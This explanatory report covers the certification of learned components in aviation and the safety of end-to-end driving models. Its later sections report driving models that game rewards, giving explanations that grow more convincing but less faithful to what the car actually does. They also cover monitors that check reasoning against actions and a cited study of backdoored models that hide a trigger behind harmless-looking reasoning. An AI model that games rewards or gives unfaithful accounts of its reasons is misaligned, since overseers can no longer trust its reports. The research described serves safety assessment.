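Brat's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the bound assumes the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. He thinks this is likely for predicting climb rates, another of EASA's examples, because future flights will resemble the many already recorded, but he does not think it holds for finding runways. His team instead built a series of test sets that differed more and more from the training data and watched how quickly performance fell. This helps an engineer judge how much novelty the network can tolerate, but it does not give a bound with a known confidence.

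Even a valid bound covers only average performance, and a good average can hide constant failures in low sun, as it did with the traffic light. To get a 1% margin in each of 100 parts of the ODD, a developer would need about 61,000 samples in each, or 6.1 million in total.

### Reaching one failure in a billion

Developers can measure the error rate of a learned component. Conventional aviation software has no failure rate, so nobody had to compare one with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The table shows how long a fleet of 100 aircraft, each landing ten times a day, would have to fly without a failure to show with 99.9% confidence that it meets each limit. It assumes one landing per flight hour.

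| DAL | Limit per landing | Flawless landings needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 690,000 | Just under 2 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 69 million | About 190 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | About 19,000 years |

Direct testing becomes infeasible between DAL C and DAL B, which is where EASA set its limit. Hoeffding's inequality would not help at DAL A, because a margin of one in a billion requires nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ samples.

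The rest of the system has to provide the remaining reliability. Suppose 69,000 flawless approaches support a limit of one dangerously wrong position in 10,000. The aircraft also has a satellite navigation receiver, and a monitor withdraws the guidance if the two positions disagree. If the monitor misses one wrong position in 100,000, dangerous guidance reaches the pilot at most once in a billion approaches. The monitor only compares two positions, so engineers can write it as conventional code and verify it under DO-178C. They can calculate the failure rate of the receiver's hardware in the usual way.

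As with the traffic light's radio signal, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures have separate causes. If the camera system and the receiver share a database that has the wrong location and dimensions for a runway, they may agree on the same wrong answer.

The monitor's figure also needs evidence. Showing that it misses at most one error in 100,000 takes about 690,000 wrong positions, and the network produces only one in every 10,000 approaches. Engineers therefore have to create errors artificially, and the test is fair only if these resemble real ones. A monitor can easily catch a position that jumps by a kilometre, but if the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway beside it, the position would be wrong by a steady hundred metres or so, and a monitor with loose tolerances might miss that. With tighter tolerances, the monitor would catch the error but would also withdraw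 good guidance more often, perhaps close to the ground.

At Level 1 the pilot also acts as a monitor. This is a safeguard in clear weather, when the pilot can see whether the outline on the display matches the runway. But a monitor can stop watching, as the Tempe operator did when she looked at her phone. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

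*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers adding protection around a neural network as a way to certify it. Under Issue 02, such protection can make a system safer, but the network still needs the full evidence for its assigned level. To use a network protected this way in a DAL A function, a developer would therefore have to argue for more than the multiplication.

### MLEAP and the missing methods

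EASA knew that Issue 02 did not always explain how to meet the objectives it set. It looked to Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, to help complete the means of compliance. MLEAP worked on methods and tools for measuring generalisation, judging whether data are complete and representative, and testing robustness. These are the difficult areas in the runway example.

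Its final report is dated May 2024, two months after Issue 02, so EASA could not have included the final results in that version. The results do not seem to have closed the gap in guidance since. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use for concepts such as the ODD of a learned component. It also finds little guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for learning.

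Two honest developers could meet LM-04 with very different evidence from the same recordings. One might count every frame as a sample and report a 1% margin, while the other might count every approach and report a 43% margin. Without an agreed method, the outcome depends on whether the certification engineer asks what each developer counted as a sample.

### Draft rules and a third concept paper

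EASA began turning the guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It published the notice on 10 November 2025 and opened it to comments for three months. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act and proposes detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance for trustworthy AI. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02, so the draft rules also concern Levels 1 and 2.

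They are generic, and EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to fit them into the regulations for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 mentions only the first notice.

Unlike Issue 02, the draft rules cover unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a summary on a drone website, reports that they exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in use. If these are the only exclusions, the draft rules would allow systems whose failure could be hazardous, which Issue 02 does not. However, the summary is weak evidence for the wording of a regulation.

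On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, announcing that it completes the technical scope of the agency's AI roadmap. The new issue adds coverage of Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August.

| Document | Reinforcement learning | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 02, March 2024 | Acknowledged, but outside what EASA would initially accept | Outside the scope; EASA classes them as hybrid AI and leaves them to later versions |
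| NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Outside the scope; a later extension will cover it | Outside the scope; a later extension will cover generative AI |
| Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Within the scope | Within the scope, with limits on how critical the use may be |

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so there are no labelled examples to check. Each action changes the model's next input, so the steps are not independent samples. Developers can still freeze the trained model and count whole simulated flights as samples. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, but only to flights in that simulator.

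According to mefby's essay, Proposed Issue 03 allows developers to use models they did not train, including language models, if the use is not too critical and they evaluate performance carefully. A company that buys such a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it could hardly meet the data objectives written for the runway network. It has to rely on performance tests, which are weaker evidence, and this is presumably why EASA limits how critical the use can be. EASA excludes artificial general intelligence because no one can currently certify it.

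Proposed Issue 03 also introduces the concept of net safety benefit. Certification normally considers only the harm a system could do by failing. Under the proposal, an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual if an EASA board approves. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. There is a good case for the proposal, because if runway guidance prevents accidents at airfields without radio beams, expensive certification that keeps it out of small aircraft also leads to deaths.

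To be allowed to provide less evidence, developers would first have to demonstrate the benefit, which is difficult before the system has much of a record. EASA proposes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them. These would show how often the runway network is right, but not whether pilots come to rely on it too much, because no pilot would be using it.

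### Waiting for a first approval

Developers do not have to wait for the regulation, because EASA issued a special condition for machine learning in April 2022. A special condition is a set of extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not adequately cover. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a consultation by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, identifies the gap in the certification specifications for small aeroplanes.

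The first approvals have taken longer than EASA hoped. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists its guidance, research and draft rules but no approved system, and describes assistance to aircrew as a use still being explored.

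Developers also lack an agreed industry standard. EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing one jointly, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that it was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

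## The FAA, Collins's cruise-altitude network and the joint aviation standard

EASA wrote general guidance before approving any learned component. The FAA instead asked companies to propose real products and worked out with them, one project at a time, what evidence was needed. The leading example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot.

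Collins had studied the problem for some years. Its engineer Matthew Carrico chaired the industry project that produced *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), which examined how machine learning could be certified. The FAA and EASA both later endorsed the concerns raised in the report.

### A function that could do little harm

An airliner's most economical altitude changes as it burns fuel and as the wind varies. Conventional software can calculate that altitude, but the calculation is demanding. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company replaced this calculation with a compact network in a function called Recommended Cruise Level.

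The function is DAL D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. A poor recommendation would normally waste fuel rather than endanger anyone. Collins and the FAA chose it so that they could work out what evidence a learned component needs without putting flights at much risk. Kyle Ford of Collins told a business aviation conference that the function gave pilots nothing new and that the goal was to test the certification path, which took more than a year of work with the FAA (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

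DAL D also avoids the traceability problem, as Dmitriev and colleagues found.

The function is also unusually easy to specify. As with ACAS Xu's table, the older algorithm supplies the intended answer, so the developers can presumably generate as many labelled examples as they need. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, names three common uses of AI in aviation: solving equations that are too slow to solve in flight, recognising features in an image, and perceiving an aircraft's surroundings. The cruise network only has to do the first. Its success is weak evidence about a network that finds runways in camera images, because no older algorithm can supply the right answer for every image.

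### An agreed method, but no known product

The FAA uses issue papers to settle certification questions that its existing rules and guidance do not clearly answer. Collins started the process with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, intended use and ODD;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure;
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other criteria.

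The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no error rates or test sizes, so their account doesn't show how demanding the agreed evidence was.

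The agreement is a means of compliance, which The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines as an acceptable way of complying with a regulation. To get a product approved, Collins must then demonstrate that the finished equipment meets the requirements the agreement specifies and obtain the FAA's authorisation under the relevant TSO. Installing the equipment also requires approval. The FAA states that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again to incorporate AI.

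The published accounts give no sign that approval has followed. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, nor Evans mentions an authorised product. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both regulators as still developing guidance and names no certified system. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement on how to certify one network, at the lowest level that has any safety effect. They go too far in concluding that the project showed novel algorithms "can be certified under existing processes".

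Issue papers let the FAA tailor the required evidence to each product, but they give the next applicant limited help. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market. Its roadmap set early 2026 for position papers, which would draw general policy from several issue papers, but gave no date for advisory circulars, which would give every applicant the same guidance.

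### Learned and learning systems

One of the roadmap's seven principles is to treat "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, differently from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation.

For a learned system, the developer can complete the safety work before release. If Collins retrained its network every month on fuel data collected from airlines, each version would still be learned AI, but it would need its own safety evidence before going into an aircraft. The cost of producing that evidence limits how often a company can update. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, who spoke on the same panel as Ford, hoped for a way to update models periodically without full recertification, and said that industry and regulators still had to define one.

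Nobody could assess every version of a system that keeps learning, so the developer would have to show that the learning process itself can't make it unsafe. The FAA suggested that this might require new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. It gave such systems low priority and expected them to remain at the research stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029).

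### A tool, not a copilot

Another principle is "Avoid Personification", which the FAA explains as treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human" and justifies with two safety reasons.

When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for doing the task properly moves to the system's designer. People may lose sight of this if they describe the system as a colleague who made a mistake. Pilots also need to know how a system fails. A pilot who thinks of it as a person will watch for the wrong signs, such as the slowness or forgetfulness of a tired copilot. A network can perform perfectly until it receives an unfamiliar input and then give an absurd answer.

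The FAA therefore says that AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, in which crew members share work and check one another. It even avoids the phrase "trust in AI" in the roadmap. EASA is less strict and calls its Level 2 "human–AI teaming". The FAA would treat most questions about dividing work between pilots and AI as ordinary automation questions, unless AI adds a new risk.

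Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, makes the responsibilities more specific. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, assigns them to four groups. Suppose that a cruise network recommends an altitude the aircraft can't reach:

| Possible cause | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| A bug in the training program | Developers of the training software |
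| No heavily loaded aircraft in the training data | Developers of the model |
| Rounding the weights changed the answer | Engineers who turned the model into aircraft software |
| Any of these | The applicant, who is responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft |

The causes are illustrative, but they show why the principle is useful. Describing each of them as "the AI got it wrong" would be accurate but would not help anyone correct the fault.

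### Six measurements of a trained model

The FAA has also told companies in meetings what it wants to know about a finished model, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics from those meetings. Applicants must turn these characteristics into requirements for their own system and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples below are invented.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible requirement for a cruise network |
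|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data used to build the model | Matches the older algorithm on 99.9% of those examples |
| Behaviour | Outputs both inside and outside the ODD | Gives no recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the permitted range |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Costs on average at most 0.2% more fuel than the algorithm on new flights |
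| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | The developer has 99% confidence in the fuel figure |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by at most 1,000 feet |
| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid inputs | Examples cover all valid combinations of weight, wind and temperature |

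A network that memorised its examples would score well on precision but poorly on expected error, so both measures are necessary. Reluplex tested the ACAS Xu networks for sensitivity, and a verification tool may be able to prove a limit on sensitivity for a small network.

Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the ODD. In the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu, another Collins engineer, explains that developers commonly take the lowest and highest value of each input and allow every combination. But real inputs are related. In a standard atmosphere, the air is about 15°C at sea level and −57°C at 36,000 feet, but this method would also include 15°C at 36,000 feet. A tool might then report a failure that no aircraft could encounter.

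Liu proposes instead using the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every recorded point. The hull excludes many impossible combinations, and current tools can work with it directly. It also excludes any real condition that lies beyond the recorded data, so the usefulness of a proof over the hull depends on how complete the data are.

### The joint standard

An industry standard could replace some of these separate negotiations. SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 have worked on one together since 2019, with members from industry, regulators and universities. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It follows the "Statement of Concerns" the two groups published in 2021. Its editor, David Redman, also co-wrote the 2020 industry study.

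Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drew on AMLAS, UL 4600 and a French white paper, though they don't say which idea came from which source. The draft clearly resembles AMLAS in having separate processes for requirements, data, model design and verification. UL 4600's influence is harder to identify, because the draft sets objectives for developers to meet, much as DO-178C does, whereas under UL 4600 developers write their own safety argument. The draft also shares EASA's W-shaped process and concept of learning assurance.

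The draft's main unit is the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For runway guidance, this would include the network and the code that prepares each camera image. The committee groups them because testing each piece of software separately can't show that the installed model still behaves like the trained one.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, sets out the limits of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C, in aircraft and air traffic management. It excludes information security and human factors. Developers may not use the standard for a system whose hazard assessment results in a level above C. The cruise network would qualify, but runway guidance in fog would not if a false outline could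 be catastrophic. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

### Judging the process or the model

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA complains that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the model they install. There is a good argument for this complaint, because developers can measure a network's error rate, unlike that of conventional software, most easily at the levels the standard covers. By the failure-free formula, they would need about 6,900 independent samples without an error to show with 99.9% confidence that a network meets the reference figure of one in 1,000 for DAL D, and about 690,000 for DAL C. If the network imitates an algorithm, a computer could run either test, provided the samples resemble real flights.

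SMIRK's emergency brake also supports the FAA's position. Its developers completed every stage of AMLAS, but the test results show how often it missed the construction worker only when they are broken down by pedestrian.

But test results can be misleading if the process was flawed. Brat's team, for example, tested a classifier on near-copies of its training images. An inspector couldn't discover the overlap by running the finished classifier on the same test set, and would need records of how the developers divided the data. The FAA's own list also includes data completeness, which depends on those records.

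The committee replied in its presentation that the draft takes a performance-based approach, with system-level requirements for performance and data quality, and applies more rigour where failure would be worse. It also argued that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This distinction fits conventional code better than it fits a network whose requirements permit one error in 1,000 uses. Elsewhere in the presentation, the committee equated safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors, which is much closer to the FAA's view.

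The disagreement therefore seems to be about emphasis, since a regulator needs both kinds of evidence. The FAA's roadmap also proposed a separate industry standard for "black-box" validation, which judges a model by its inputs and outputs. The standard would apply only where such validation is adequate.

The FAA is exploring another approach with NASA, called Overarching Properties, in which developers argue that a system has three properties. Intent means that its specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that it behaves as specified, and innocuity means that nothing else in it does unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can't trace a network's unwanted behaviour to particular weights. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE, adapted the approach to machine learning. The approach resembles a safety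 case more than a list of objectives, because the developer has to explain why the evidence supports each property.

### Still a draft

The joint standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Worked examples, once due in the second quarter of 2026, are now planned for June 2027, as is a paper on reinforcement learning. Developers may have the standard for six months before they see how the committee would apply it.

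The document's title has also changed, from "Process Standard" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to "Development and Assurance considerations" on the working group's current page. The new title fits the FAA's complaint better, but it doesn't show that the contents have changed to address that complaint.

EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rules, and it published the first draft of those rules in November 2025, before the standard was finished. Once the standard is published, the FAA and EASA must each still accept it as a means of compliance. If only one of them does, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They recommend that the two regulators assess some early projects jointly and accept each other's findings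 where possible.

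## Driving with end-to-end and language models

Aviation regulators have so far favoured learned components that have a narrow task and can do little harm. Some car developers are instead moving towards one large model that does most of the driving. Uber's test car had separate software modules for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, and engineers could examine the data passed between them. An end-to-end driving model takes in camera images and produces a path, with no engineer-designed interfaces in between. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does this using a language model that also accepts images, and it often writes a sentence explaining the path.

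Waymo and Wayve have described research models of this kind, EMMA and LINGO-2 respectively. But much of the independent testing has been done on NVIDIA's Alpamayo, because NVIDIA published the weights, so anyone can run it.

### How Alpamayo turns images into a path

NVIDIA describes the first version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The released model has about 10 billion weights, more than 1,000 times as many as SMIRK's pedestrian detector. Its inputs are recent camera images and the car's own recent movements, and it produces each path in four steps:

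1. An image encoder converts the images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. This takes 3 milliseconds.
2. A language model called Cosmos-Reason processes these tokens together with the car's movements, in 17 milliseconds.
3. The language model writes an explanation of about 40 tokens, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. This takes 70 milliseconds.
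4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. They describe the next 6.4 seconds of driving and take 9 milliseconds to produce.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Ordinary equations of motion then convert the accelerations and curvatures into positions on the road.

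NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate human driving, using 80,000 hours of recordings from 25 countries. It then added 700,000 clips with explanations. Each explanation names a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and may cite only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision. Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of these explanations, and people wrote or verified roughly a tenth. Finally, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations and the paths.

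NVIDIA tested whether the explanations helped in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The car left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version trained without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so this could be due to chance. The distance between events for which the car was at fault barely changed, at just under 0.9 km. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention, but did not report the mileage. The research is promising but gives only weak support to NVIDIA's description of the model as "a practical path towards Level 4 autonomous driving".

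### What the safety methods lose

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded how it classified Elaine Herzberg and what path it predicted for her at each moment. After a similar crash with an end-to-end model, investigators would have the images, the planned path and perhaps a sentence of explanation. They could see that the car had not slowed down, but they would struggle to tell whether the model had failed to detect the pedestrian or had predicted that she would stop.

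Developers have the same problem before release. In the traffic-light example, the developer could compare the classifier's output with the actual colour of the light and set a limit on missed reds. Alpamayo has no such output. A tester can count how often the car stops at red lights, but the model may miss a light and stop only because the car in front did, and that stop would wrongly count as recognising the light. To measure recognition, the tester has to find or stage approaches in which the light is the only reason to stop.

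The list of functional insufficiencies also becomes harder to complete. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that driving models built from vision-language models can inherit their tendency to hallucinate objects, which may cause a car to brake for nothing. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is impractical to prove such a system safe in every scenario, because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the surroundings, and dangerous scenarios are so rare that most recorded data contain little information about them.

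AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 expect developers to specify, inspect and correct their training data, which is only partly possible here. NVIDIA controls its driving recordings, but it did not train its model from scratch. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) pairs the later Alpamayo 1.5 with Cosmos-Reason-2, which NVIDIA developed from an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL. A carmaker that buys the finished product has even less control over the data used to train it.

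The machine-written explanations are another weak point. NVIDIA checked its explanations with an automatic grader that agreed with people 92% of the time. In a related task, Chembu and colleagues had a language model mark which objects in each of 3,189 street scenes affected the car's behaviour, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the results.

### Whether the path depends on the explanation

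The explanation could make up for some of these losses. A tester can compare a plain-English intermediate output, such as "Slow down for the red light", with the image. But the explanation is evidence about the driving only if the path depends on it, and Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee that. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the action expert has access to the language model's internal state for the images, the car's movements and the explanation. It could therefore compute a path from the images and movements alone.

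In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of dependence in models they trained themselves. They built a set of 50,000 driving examples from real recordings, with explanations written by GPT-4.1. They then trained versions of one model with different inputs missing. In the complete version, they also replaced the images or the model's stated decision with contradictory ones before it planned a path. The scores are out of 100, for driving three seconds ahead in simulation.

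| Version or test | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, explanation, and the car's speed, history and route | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Trained without images or explanation | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Trained without speed, history or route | 79.2 | 6.6% |
| Complete version, contradictory images | 92.3 | Not given |
| Complete version, contradictory decision | 92.2 | Not given |

A model that cannot see scores as well on this measure as one that can, because a car's speed and recent path usually indicate where it will be in three seconds. The result casts as much doubt on the test as on the models, since a car that continued as before would have scored well for most of the drive through Tempe.

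In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent history, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned turn changed direction too, but in every case they inspected, the explanation still supported the original, correct turn.

These models may depend more on such shortcuts than Alpamayo does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied four published models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They kept the scene fixed and altered the explanation, for instance by changing a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the road was clear. Because any change of wording can disturb a model, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

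effect of meaning = change in path after the alteration − change in path after the paraphrase

They then compared the effect with that of blanking the cameras. In all four models, changing the meaning moved the path only slightly by comparison. They also used image-editing software to remove the object an explanation had cited, such as a parked lorry, and ran the model again. They conclude that explanation and driving are only weakly connected.

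*VLADriveBench* (2026) also altered explanations, but in a driving simulator, and reached a different result for Alpamayo. According to the summary in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), it found that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations do affect its actions, while those of another model, ORION, have no effect. ORION's result is unsurprising because its planner receives a separate signal from the language model instead of the text.

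The two findings on Alpamayo are compatible if the explanation has a real but small effect on the path. Blanking the cameras is also a severe comparison, since it removes most of the information the model needs. On a straight road with a car ahead, there may be only one sensible path, whatever the explanation. For a safety case, though, the developer would have to show that the path depends on the explanation in the dangerous scenes, which an average over many scenes can't show.

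Chembu and colleagues tested whether models understand what affects the car. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have moved off if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, against 71% for the general model it is paired with and 46% for random guessing. The score probably understates what Alpamayo understands, because replies the marking program could not interpret counted as wrong, and a model trained to write driving explanations may no longer answer questions in the required form. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with accuracy of the planned path (r = −0.1). A developer therefore can't use good driving scores as evidence of good explanations, or the reverse.

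### Rewards that improved the wrong thing

NVIDIA had noticed the mismatch between explanations and paths, and tried to remove it by training a small version of Alpamayo-R1, with half a billion weights, using three rewards. For the first, a language model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. For the second, which measured consistency, a program converted the path into simple movements, such as gentle braking, and awarded one point if they matched the manoeuvre in the explanation. The third, for safety, penalised dangerous paths.

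| Training | Explanation grade | Path matches explanation | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With explanation reward | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With explanation and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the explanation alone made it more convincing but less accurate as a description of what the car would do. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have thought the model had improved greatly. The consistency reward corrected this, but it checks only that the explanation and the path agree. A model can earn it by driving as it wrote, or by writing an explanation to fit the path it would have produced from the images anyway. Yu and colleagues cite a later study in which people judged Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement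 learning, and found that the paths often improved while the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

Song and colleagues got a similar result with rewards for accurate positions and speeds. Their untrained model scored 37 in closed-loop simulation, and reinforcement learning raised this to 85. But a model trained the same way without the car's speed, history and route scored only 55 and collided in 20% of cases, twice as often as the untrained model. They conclude that the model had learned from the reward to use shortcuts instead of looking at the road. The evidence is less decisive than they suggest, since 55 is still better than the untrained model's 37.

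Chembu and colleagues also attribute the loss of understanding to rewards. The loss was largest in models whose rewards tied the explanation to ordinary recorded paths, and smallest where the reward graded answers to questions separately. This explanation is plausible but needs a controlled test, because they compared only four pairs of models, which also differ in other ways.

### What the vehicle papers took from alignment research

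Alignment researchers had studied both problems years earlier. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed how a system can earn a reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2023, "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think", by Miles Turpin and others, examined explanations that leave out the real reason for a model's answer.

The vehicle papers differ in how much they draw on alignment research. *Alpamayo-R1* has a section on "post-training alignment" that cites the 2017 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it credits research on AI feedback for the idea of its explanation grader. Its review of related work does not mention research on unfaithful explanations, though that research bears directly on its claim to offer interpretable driving. Song and colleagues describe the fault as "shortcut learning", a more general term from machine learning, and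 their literature review also does not mention research on unfaithful explanations.

Chembu and colleagues (2026) do not discuss this research in their review of related work, but three other papers from that year draw on it. *VLADriveBench* cites Turpin's paper, and Manalu and colleagues adapted their tests from this line of work. Yu and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models with hidden malicious training wrote harmless-looking reasoning while acting on a secret trigger. In this small group of papers, the training methods appeared before the warnings about them, and mostly different people introduced the two.

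### Checking the path from outside

If developers can't verify the large model, they can put a simpler system around it. Yu and colleagues tried using Alpamayo's explanation as a specification and checking at each moment whether the path satisfies it. They collected 150 explanations and their paths from simulation, and judged each explanation by hand. A third were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there, such as a car in the wrong lane. They judged 61 of the 75 explanations for keeping in lane to be sound, but only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes.

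Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't match the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch is a warning sign. But a perfect mismatch detector would have stopped the car for 19 acceptable paths as well as the seven unsafe ones, and it would have missed the other two unsafe paths. It also wouldn't help when the explanation is wrong and the path follows it.

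The monitor that Yu and colleagues built measures the path relative to the lane on the map, so that following a bend does not look like a lane change, and passes the result to a language model to judge. It scored between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the language model, on a scale that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. One person labelled most of the examples. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the scores do not apply to ordinary driving.

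A checker that ignores the explanation can use firmer rules. Yu and colleagues mention Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For a car at speed v behind another at speed u, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

where ρ is the following car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can count on, and B is the hardest braking the car ahead could manage. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and a, b and B at 2, 6 and 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least 22 metres. If the obstacle is stationary, the last term disappears and the gap rises to 47 metres. The checker rejects any path that comes closer.

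Engineers can write this rule as a requirement, trace it to code and test it, just as they could with the radar brake. But the checker needs the other car's position and speed, which Alpamayo's path does not include. The developer has to add separate object detection, preferably with radar or lidar so that it doesn't fail together with the cameras. That brings back some of the modules that the large model replaced, along with their insufficiencies. For example, a checker that relied on Uber's tracker would also have gotten Herzberg's path wrong.

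The exchange is still a good one, because detecting obstacles is a much narrower task than driving, and ISO/PAS 8800 is better suited to obstacle detection. But a distance rule prevents only certain collisions. It would not have made Waymo's cars wait for school buses or remember a police officer's signal.

Some monitors compare the planned path with the predicted movements of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback system if the two conflict. The fallback could be a complete conventional driving system. The car then needs a rule for which system is in charge, and Uber's test car had none. The fallback also needs a safe action for every situation. Pulling over is a reasonable default, but it was the wrong action in the Cruise crash.

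Simulation is the other main substitute for what engineers can no longer inspect. He and colleagues define the remaining risk as

R = E[f(x)]

where x is a scenario drawn at random from those the car will meet, and f(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. They propose that developers prove R to be below an agreed threshold and then keep lowering it, accepting that the car will fail in some scenarios. This is the sum over known and unknown scenarios from the discussion of road testing, written as an average, and it has the same weak point. The proof holds only if the simulated scenarios occur as often, and unfold in the same way, as real ones. He and colleagues warn that ordinary simulation can seriously underestimate risk for this reason.

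NVIDIA's simulator reconstructs real streets from recordings, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so nobody brakes when it cuts in. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the images become unreliable there. The excluded events may include the most dangerous.

### ISO 21448 applied to Alpamayo

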